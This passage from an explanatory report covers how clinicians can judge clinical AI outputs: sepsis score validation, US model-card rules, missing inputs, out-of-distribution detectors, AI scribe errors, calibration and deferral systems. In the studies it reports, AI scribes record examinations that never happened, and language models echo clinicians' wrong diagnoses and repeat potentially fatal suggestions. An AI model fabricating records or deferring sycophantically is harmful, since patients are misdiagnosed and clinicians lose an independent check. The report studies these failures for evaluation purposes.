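Epic released a second version in 2022, a different kind of model that is built from many small decision trees and that a hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A nurse who changes employer may therefore see sepsis scores on the same 0-to-100 scale but from a different model.

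The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, was consistent with these results this time. But the researchers got that figure in a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic, a source that nurses cannot consult.

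To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model flagged 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in their analysis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60 per cent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because no blood count was available in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

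A score of 30 is more than twice the threshold at Michigan but below the threshold at Emory, so a user who doesn't know the local threshold can't interpret the score. Predictive value also differs twofold between Michigan and Oregon. Even if Epic had written it honestly, a single national label would have been wrong for most of these hospitals.

The last row of the table comes from a known limitation. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. If those patients are included, the share of sepsis cases at Michigan for which the model gave advance warning falls from 60 per cent to about 42. A doctor who knew about the limitation could order the blood count sooner, and would treat a low score in the first hour as uninformative.

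The model also seems to be weaker at predicting sepsis that begins in hospital than sepsis that patients arrive with. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours. The improved accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers collected their data after the alerts had gone live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders as part of their criteria for sepsis. They did not test whether the new model saves lives.

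### HTI-1 and HTI-5

American regulators tried to show users such facts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From 2012, the certification rules covered showing users the source or citation behind decision support (ASTP/ONC 2025, published under the office's former name). That works for a reminder based on a published guideline, but a predictive model may have no guideline to cite.

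In December 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which extended the idea to predictive tools, including AI, that developers supply as part of certified software. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each tool, covering who built and funded it, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. Certified software supports care at more than 96 per cent of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, so the rule reached much further than any single hospital's contract could.

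In late December 2025 the office proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would remove the model card and risk management requirements. The final version, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria rather than the proposed 34, but it still drops the model cards completely. Developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or undergo certification audits of how they monitor and manage a model's risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and the HTI-1 requirements remain in force until then.

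According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC gave three main reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. The health department puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, but we can infer little from that figure about what the model cards cost.

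A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the card requirements. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that govern, buy and check software. A commentary on Mondaq called the requirements narrow but among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirements.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because clinicians can benefit from the cards without opening them. If a hospital's AI committee reads a card once and sets a higher alert threshold, every nurse benefits. Still, it's fair to ask the cards' defenders for evidence that the cards improved anyone's decisions, and a count of public comments doesn't provide it. It would be more useful to compare users' catch rates and false override rates with and without the information.

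The FDA does not review decision support tools that are exempt from device regulation, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for these tools. This is slightly overstated, because a developer who wants the exemption still has to disclose a good deal. But the exemption only gives developers a reason to disclose, whereas HTI-1 required disclosure of a fixed list of information.

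### What the makers of authorised devices publish

FDA authorisation does not guarantee that a hospital can find the facts it needs about a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. About 47 per cent of the summaries did not report the study design, and 53 per cent did not report the size of the training sample. More than 95 per cent gave no demographic information, so a radiologist can rarely learn from them whether a detector works as well in old patients as in young ones.

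*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) found a similar result in a larger sample. It scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the accuracy of the model. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries reported no performance figure. Scores improved by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good practice in 2021.

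These studies examined public summaries, and manufacturers may well tell the FDA and their customers more. A figure missing from a summary doesn't mean nobody ran the test. But a doctor who isn't involved in buying the device, or a small hospital comparing products before contacting vendors, may have only the public summary.

### From the purchasing committee to the bedside

Documentation, including the instructions required by the EU's AI Act and the information required by HTI-1, mostly informs the hospital that buys a system. The American government said that HTI-1 would let clinical users assess the algorithms behind their decisions. However, Healthcare Dive reported that developers only had to open the information to "a limited set of identified users", so a nurse might never have access to it. Even a nurse with access would have to leave the patient's record, find the card and read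 31 attributes while an alert was waiting.

The hospital can act on the nurse's behalf. It can refuse a product, restrict it to the patients it suits, set the threshold and compare the vendor's promises with what happens on the wards. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals should now write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and demand them again with every model update. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and are less likely to have staff who can interpret the answers. Even a good committee will not be there when an alert arrives, so ward staff need some of what it learned.

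Short labels inside the interface could give users this information. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 interviews with developers of tools that analyse behaviour such as facial expressions to detect mental and neurological conditions. The developers broadly recommended a quick summary for busy settings, with more detail available for complex cases. They were describing what they thought clinicians needed, so the interviews don't show whether clinicians would read the summaries.

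For the sepsis model, such a label could be very short. If Michigan set its alerts at the study's threshold of 14, the label could state that about 13 in 100 flagged patients develop sepsis, that more than half of sepsis cases are not flagged in advance, and that a first-hour score means little without a blood count. The last point would be even more useful if it appeared only when the count was missing, because staff soon stop noticing a warning that is always on the screen.

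A label like this could also do harm. A nurse who learns that 87 of every 100 flagged patients don't develop sepsis may start to dismiss alerts, including some of the 13 that are right. The label doesn't show which alerts are right, so it needs to come with a next step. Wong and colleagues suggest a bedside screen by a nurse or a short team discussion to separate true alerts from false ones.

The hospital would also have to supply the numbers. Epic could write the warning about the blood count, but the 13 in 100 figure comes from Michigan, and the figure at Oregon was 26 in 100. Many American hospitals install sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, so they have no local figure to put on a label.

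## Checking and correcting the inputs

A nurse may know that a sepsis model misses many cases and still have no idea whether it has missed this one. To judge a single output, the user needs to be able to answer three questions about the case:

- Did the system receive correct and complete inputs?
- Does the case resemble those on which the developer tested the system?
- Can the user get to the same evidence without relying on the system?

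A quality reviewer checking a "low risk" rating, for example, needs to know whether the software received the temperature log and whether anyone has tested the software on this kind of filling line. Even if both answers are yes, the rating could be wrong, so the reviewer also needs to be able to read the log.

### Missing and outdated values

Many risk models need a number for every input, but patients' records often have gaps. A test may not have been ordered, or a monitor may have failed to send its reading. Software often fills such gaps with estimates (imputation) and then calculates the score. Unless the screen marks the estimates, the score looks as reliable as one based entirely on measurements.

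The crudest way to fill in a missing value is to use the average for all patients. This can mislead because, as *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* notes, the frequency of measurement often depends on how abnormal staff expect the result to be. Patients with a missing value may therefore differ from those without one. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends estimating the value when the prediction model runs, using a statistical model built for that purpose. It also describes software that calculated a patient's risk of nausea after surgery while the patient was under anaesthetic. By then the physician could no longer fill in missing details, so a request for them would have come too late.

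Gaps in a patient's history are harder to spot. *Development of risk prediction models to predict urine culture growth for adults* explains that researchers working from a hospital's records cannot tell whether a missing test was never done or just not recorded. Its planned model has to count unrecorded events as not having happened. If a patient's kidney disease is recorded only at another hospital, the inputs to such a model would make the patient appear healthier than they are.

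A value can also be real but out of date. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, the model sometimes attributed an earlier test result to the current visit, or presented a chronic condition as a new complaint. An old normal result could reassure a doctor about a patient who has since got worse. If the screen shows when staff took each measurement, the doctor may notice that a result is old.

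### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model estimates the chance that an emergency patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and the hospital wants a senior doctor to see anyone at 20 per cent or more. One patient has a fast pulse and low blood pressure. Nobody has measured the patient's lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

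The model calculates the risk as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For this patient, z = −3.4 + 0.6 × lactate, where −3.4 covers everything else in the record. The software fills in the hospital's average lactate of 1.5, which gives z = −2.5 and a risk of 8 per cent. If the laboratory later reports a lactate of 4.0, z rises to −1.0 and the risk to 27 per cent.

| | Screen that hides the gap | Screen that shows the gap |
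|---|---|---|
| First score | 8 per cent | 8 per cent, but anywhere from 6 to 33 per cent for a lactate between 1.0 and 4.5 |
| Lactate | Not mentioned | "Not measured. Hospital average of 1.5 used." |
| Likely next step | The patient stays in the ordinary queue. | The doctor orders a lactate test and reruns the score. |
| Outcome | The score reaches 27 per cent only if someone orders the test for another reason. | The score reaches 27 per cent, and a senior doctor sees the patient. |

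The range matters because it crosses the 20 per cent threshold. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a way to produce such a range. The software fills the gap several times with different plausible values, calculates a risk for each, and reports the spread along with the average. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, instead propose leaving the missing value out and switching to a smaller model with adjusted weights for the remaining inputs. That avoids making up a lactate value, but the doctor would still need to know that the full model might give a different answer.

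The FDA already recommends that some decision support software show missing inputs. But if a fitter patient's risk would stay below 5 per cent whatever their lactate level, a message about the missing lactate would only distract the doctor. The doctor also needs to be able to correct a value that is present but wrong, such as a pulse of 12 that should be 112, and rerun the score straight away.

### Cases outside the tested range

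Inputs can be complete and up to date but still unlike anything the system has handled before. A head scan may be blurred because the patient moved, or it may show a disease that was absent from the training data. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution". Simple rules can catch some of them, such as one that rejects a child's scan if the software is only for adults. But rules that check the patient's age or the scanner's settings can't detect a pen mark on the skin, so some developers add a detector that examines the image itself.

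The detector scores how well each input fits the training data, and the software can warn the user or withhold its output if the fit is poor. Some methods use the model's confidence. If a skin model gives 51 per cent to "malignant" and 49 per cent to "benign", the detector treats the image as suspect. Others compare the numbers that represent the image inside the model with those for the training images. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures how far the new image lies from the training images, giving less weight to differences in directions where the training images vary a lot.

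These detectors can be worse at detecting marks that look more out of place. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on skin images without ink marks, then tested whether 40 detection methods could detect ink. The Mahalanobis score was much better at detecting red ink than black ink, even though red ink looks more like the reddish lesions the model had learned to examine. The researchers attribute this to colour differences lying mostly in directions the score gives little weight. Across seven benchmarks, which included chest X-rays and factory photographs of pills, most methods did worse on marks that looked unlike the region of interest.

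*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of these methods don't measure unfamiliarity at all. Some measure how uncertain a model is about which of its known categories fits an image, not whether any of them fits. Engineers also design image models to give the same answer when irrelevant features change, which makes those answers a poor signal that something has changed. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) found that the methods that work best on ordinary photographs were likely to be a poor choice for medical images.

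A warning is a good reason to look harder, but its absence is weak evidence that the case is normal. Even without a warning, a radiologist can open the scan and see that it is blurred. Factories may also monitor their inputs for gradual drift, but a stable monthly average can't show that today's photograph is in range.

### Summaries and drafted notes

Language models now summarise patients' records and, as "AI scribes", draft notes from the audio of consultations. A reader can see an invented statement in a draft and question it, but nothing in the draft shows what was left out. To find an omission, the user has to reread the source or remember the conversation, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

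Omissions are usually more common than fabrications. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran eight simulated consultations through seven commercial scribes, and omissions made up 83.8 per cent of the errors. Doctors rated 18.8 per cent of the fabrications as serious, compared with 5.3 per cent of the omissions, but omissions were so common that they still made up 60 per cent of the serious errors. The pattern was similar for record summaries. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries and found 46 reports of missing information and five of fabricated or wrong information. In one of those five, the summary described a heart valve problem as "moderate" when the cardiologist had called it "severe".

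Fabrications can also be blatant. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 per cent of the 565 notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations as having taken place during telephone calls.

These rates depend heavily on how reviewers count errors. When Fox and colleagues varied how strict their AI reviewers were, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28 to 97 per cent. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label errors in summaries by an older model. GPT-5 marked 61 per cent of the sentences in one set of hospital records as important omissions. Those records were ten times as long as their summaries, so no summary of that length could have included everything GPT-5 marked. A hospital comparing products needs to know what each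 study counted as an omission.

It is also unclear how many of these errors users catch. *From authoring to editing* notes that studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload, not whether clinicians find the mistakes. In a small experiment by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians checked for missing information in 75 reviews and found 50.4 per cent of the omissions on their own. When software highlighted source sentences that the summary might have left out, either the clinicians or the software caught 79.0 per cent, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The share that the clinicians themselves found rose only to 60.3 per cent, an increase that could have been due to chance. For long records, the software had to highlight 62 to 72 per cent of the source to meet its safety target, so a user who read every highlight would reread most of the record.

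A second AI system that just reads the source and the note and looks for problems is not a reliable substitute for human review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviewers would score a flawed note below an intact copy. They did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when something had been omitted, where guessing would give 50. The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25 and 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. People may be less prone to this weakness, since physicians in another study, cited by Fox and colleagues, caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

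### Links from each statement to its source

Many tools now link statements to the passages that support them. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reports an experiment in which members of the public used AI summaries to answer questions about medical notes. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained a fabrication, these links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5 to 70 per cent. However, the questions directed readers to the faulty statements, and a clinician checking a whole summary would not have that guidance.

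The links also need checking. Experts judged 129 of the 159 links completely correct. They took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a typical 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word note, and few clinicians could spend that long on each summary.

Linking a summary to its sources doesn't always save time. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer questions about patients with heart failure. The physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with a referenced summary and 10.30 without, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their accuracy was about the same. They valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them. Checking whole drafts can also use up the time saved. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at a Kyoto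 hospital, described in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. Reviewing AI drafts was not significantly faster than writing from scratch, though the reviewed drafts were better than the unreviewed ones.

The material a link leads to also affects how quickly and accurately users check an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI answers about science articles. Roughly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw three relevant passages were faster than those who had the full article, and about as accurate. Those who saw an AI-written explanation were also faster but missed more errors. Users often do not look at references at all. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that the rates at which users of general chatbots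 hovered over or clicked on references were below 25 per cent on every platform.

An ordinary link can't reveal an omission, because the summary has no statement to link from. Kambhamettu and colleagues included a feature that might help readers find omissions. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary used, so the reader could skim the rest for anything important. But their experiment tested fabrications, so it doesn't show how many omissions readers would catch this way.

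### Choosing records and wording the question

Users of language models often have more control over the input than users of risk scores, but they can easily misjudge what the model has received. The physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues could choose which notes to summarise, but the tool had a strict length limit, and one physician complained that it had covered only two notes. Newer models accept far more text. Even so, users may assume that a summary covers the whole record if it does not list the notes it is based on.

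The wording of a question is also an input. A doctor might describe a patient's symptoms and ask for possible causes, or might add "I think this is pneumonia". In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such additions by giving models a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and suggested next steps. They used 61 published cases and 21 configurations of models from several developers. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their answers 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they saw the case alone. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though no doubt partly by copying the list.

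The harm varied between models. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 29.8 points after seeing a wrong list, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, lost almost nothing. The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78 per cent of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

Doctors can reduce this effect by admitting doubt. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of a good list. They also suggest asking for the model's diagnoses first, especially with models that readily agree. The doctor can then add their own theory and see what changes. If pneumonia appears on the list only after the doctor mentions it, the model's agreement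 is not an independent second opinion.

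## Confidence scores and cases returned to the user

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, a number meant to show how likely the output is to be right. A radiologist with forty scans waiting could use the scores to check the doubtful outputs first, or the software could leave the most doubtful scans to the radiologist. Neither approach helps the radiologist find errors that have high scores.

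### Where the score comes from

An image classifier calculates one raw number for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns these into scores that add up to 1. With two answers, the score for the first is e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ are the raw numbers. If a head scan gets 2 for "bleed" and 0 for "no bleed", the score for "bleed" is e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent.

This score looks like a probability, but nothing in the formula ties it to how often the software is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call such scores pseudo-probabilities and warn that they can be unreliable for decisions. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. Developers choose the constant using cases with known answers. Dividing by 2 would lower the bleed score from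 88 to 73 per cent. But with only two possible answers, scaling leaves the scans in the same order, so an error that ranked among the most certain outputs still does.

Software can also make the same prediction several times and measure how much the results vary. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that identifies pills from a photograph. It makes 50 predictions, randomly switching off some of the model's connections each time, and shows the pharmacist a histogram of the results. A tall peak means the predictions agree, although all 50 can be wrong.

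### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that 90 per cent of the outputs scored at 90 per cent are right. To check this, developers take cases with known answers, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that was right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 outputs have an average score of 95 per cent, and 90 per cent of them are right. Another 400 have an average score of 70 per cent, and 75 per cent of them are right. The gap is 5 points in both groups, so the expected calibration error is 5 points.

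Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each confidence score and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. A wrong output scored at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one scored at 0.6 adds 0.36.

Confidence scores help a user find errors only if wrong outputs score lower than right ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A system that is right 92 per cent of the time and scores every output at 92 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist cannot use its scores to decide which scans to check first.

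A confidence score can also be right on average and badly wrong for a subgroup. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 scans a score of 90 per cent and gets 900 right. If 100 of the scans are from patients who have had brain surgery and the detector gets only 60 of those right, it gets 840 of the other 900 right. The radiologist sees 90 per cent on every scan, but the detector's accuracy is 60 per cent for the surgery patients and 93 per cent for the rest. Developers can calibrate for many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues consider the amount of data this takes impractical when there are more than a few possible answers.

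Software can lose its calibration at a new site even if it works just as well there. For example, a detector might be calibrated at a trauma centre where 10 per cent of scans show a bleed. In a clinic where only 2 per cent do, a scan it scores at 50 per cent would have about a 16 per cent chance of showing one, even if bleeds look identical in both places.

When a language model writes "I am 90 per cent confident", it generates that sentence in the same way as the diagnosis before it, and the number need not come from any calculation about the diagnosis. The model also calculates a probability for each word or part of a word, but this measures how likely the wording is, and the same diagnosis can be worded in many ways. Either number might still be informative, but a hospital would have to test it against known answers to find out. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026)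 ran such a test on 554 moves that GPT-4.1, an older model, made in a puzzle. The raw probabilities were higher than the share of moves that were correct, and temperature scaling reduced the difference.

### Returning uncertain cases to a person

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its score is above a threshold and returns the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a system makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and the 150 cases with the lowest scores contain 50 of them:

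| | All cases | Answered by the system | Returned to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |
| Errors | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Error rate | 8% | 3.5% | 33% |

Coverage is 85 per cent and selective risk is 3.5 per cent. Users spend their time where it is most useful, since one in three of the returned cases would have been wrong. But the other 30 errors appear certain to the user and are mixed in with 820 correct answers.

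Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user does with those 850 cases. A radiologist who checks all 1,000 outputs and catches 60 per cent of the errors leaves 32. If the radiologist instead reads the 150 returned scans carefully, getting 15 wrong, but only glances at the other 850 and catches 6 of their 30 errors, 39 errors remain. (Both totals ignore false overrides.) The selective risk of 3.5 per cent also comes from past cases, and will hold only if new cases are similar and the errors still have low scores.

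A strict confidence threshold lets fewer errors go unreviewed but can return nearly every case to the user. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in factories and sends any image scoring below 0.90 to an inspector. In a test on 270 images, it returned 237, including the only two it had misclassified, so an inspector would have had to review more than a hundred images for each error. Both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so a much lower threshold would have caught them too, but two errors are far too few to set a threshold by. The system correctly classified the 33 images it did not return, but with so few, its true accuracy on images scoring 0.90 or above could be as low as 89 per cent. The EU's draft Annex 22 also suggests considering an "undecided" result when confidence is very low.

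### Thresholds in breast screening

The largest test of confidence thresholds has probably been in breast screening. An earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, found that an AI system was less accurate than radiologists when it read every mammogram. When it handled only the 63 per cent of studies with clear results and radiologists read the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than for radiologists alone, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 1.0 point higher.

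*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. For the most suspicious, it showed a "safety net" alert only if a radiologist had already read the scan and judged it normal. It gave no assessment of the rest. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

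The normal tags may have made radiologists less likely to notice cancers that the software had missed. Radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. The software also assessed the control group's scans, but radiologists didn't see the results. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the software would have tagged as normal, or 23 per 100,000. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

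A Dutch team has proposed letting AI interpret mammograms alone when it is certain and leaving the rest to radiologists. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the team measured certainty separately from the probability of cancer, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. On past mammograms, the AI could decide 38 per cent of cases alone with almost no change in recalls or cancers found. The AI would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman whose scan it rated as certain. One of the two radiologists who first read that scan had also passed it. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists would read more of their scans.

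### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers instead of one answer and a score. Suppose a developer has 99 skin images with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on, and wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time. In the simplest version:

1. For each image, the developer subtracts the model's score for the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
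2. The developer sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* images and a permitted error rate of α, it is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.75.
3. For each new image, the software lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the score is 0.75 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a score of at least 25 per cent.

If the model gives a new image 50 per cent for eczema, 30 for psoriasis and 12 for melanoma, the doctor sees eczema and psoriasis.

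The guarantee does not require calibrated scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor model still meets the target, but with longer and less useful lists. The guarantee does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would make no statistical difference. A new camera or a different mix of patients can violate this assumption.

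Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over many patients and many possible calibration samples. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a 95 per cent set containing diseases B and D, and interprets it as a 95 per cent probability that the patient has one of them. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading. No method can guarantee coverage for each patient without further assumptions about the data. Developers can aim for a guarantee within chosen groups, such as patients over 80, but they need more data.

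Rare diseases are a particular problem. If one patient in 100 has melanoma, the sets could omit it every time and still meet the 90 per cent target. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always picks the right answer if it is in the set. This expert can identify a disease only in cases where the set includes it. A real doctor can look beyond the set, and should if melanoma is possible, because the method does not consider how dangerous each omission would be.

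### Systems that learn when to defer

A fixed threshold does not account for whether the person would do better than the AI, which learned deferral systems try to estimate from past cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe an early example from Google called CoDoC. For each training case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true answer. It learns the ranges of scores in which the AI has been more accurate than clinicians, typically the very low and very high ones, and returns the cases in between to the clinician. On past British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 per cent without missing any more cancers, but this was a simulation in which no clinician used the system.

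Such results assume that clinicians will remain as accurate as they were in the training data. If a radiologist tires over the week, a system trained on Monday's readings could return too many cases to them on Friday. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops the assumption and simulates an expert whose accuracy changes over a five-day week.

Later tests have also been less favourable to the original idea. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. A system that assigned each case to either the AI or a radiologist was right 92.0 per cent of the time, no better than the AI alone. Radiologists who always saw the AI's output reached 92.3 per cent. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist with the AI's output, the best version reached 97.5 per cent and sent 38 per cent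 of cases to radiologists.

That is a large gain, but a hospital might get much of it from a fixed rule for each finding. A version given only the type of finding, such as a fracture, did as well as versions that also used the image. The researchers had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, so the result may not hold for any single radiologist.

### How clinicians handle returned cases

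Simulations like these assume that people handle a returned case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The clinicians had no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, some clinicians saw every prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those that could mislead them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones, a far better selection than a real system could manage.

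For the conditions with misleading predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions kept clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they still missed more needed ones. Some may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though all had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. In these patients, missing a needed treatment can be more dangerous than giving an unneeded one. The cases were part of an online survey, and clinicians might behave differently with real patients.

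### Whether displayed confidence helps

The best evidence on catch rates comes from a trial of the pill-identification tool. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues had 30 pharmacists check photographs of filled prescriptions. Half saw the AI's advice with the histogram, and half saw it without. When the AI made the most dangerous error, advising them to accept the wrong pills, pharmacists with the histogram caught it in 25 of 30 decisions, compared with 23 of 30 without it, a difference too small to show much.

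Across all the kinds of advice in the trial, the catch rate was about 86 per cent with the histogram and 81 per cent without. The false override rate also rose, from about 3 to 5 per cent, mostly because pharmacists rejected more correctly filled prescriptions. Overall, 93.1 per cent of their decisions were correct with the histogram, compared with 94.2 per cent without. Lester and colleagues reasonably argue that an unnecessary second check is better than giving a patient the wrong medicine, but the number of second checks could be large. They had lowered the AI's accuracy from over 98 per cent to 79 so that pharmacists would meet enough errors. If pharmacists behaved the same way at its normal accuracy, then in 10,000 prescriptions the histogram would help them catch about eight more errors and lead them to overrule a few hundred more correct outputs.

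It is unclear how the histogram changed the way pharmacists worked. Tsai and colleagues tracked pharmacists' eyes in the same trial and found that those with the histogram looked longer at the original images. Yet Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the histogram generally decided faster.

Other experiments have found changes in trust without showing that users catch more errors. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan gave 28 American breast-care professionals ultrasound images and an AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. When the AI's confidence score was below 90 per cent, the professionals trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer, but were no more accurate. The paper also reports that high scores made them less accurate, but this finding needs confirmation because a fall of 1.5 percentage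 points is marked as statistically significant in the paper's table and one of 8.7 points is not.

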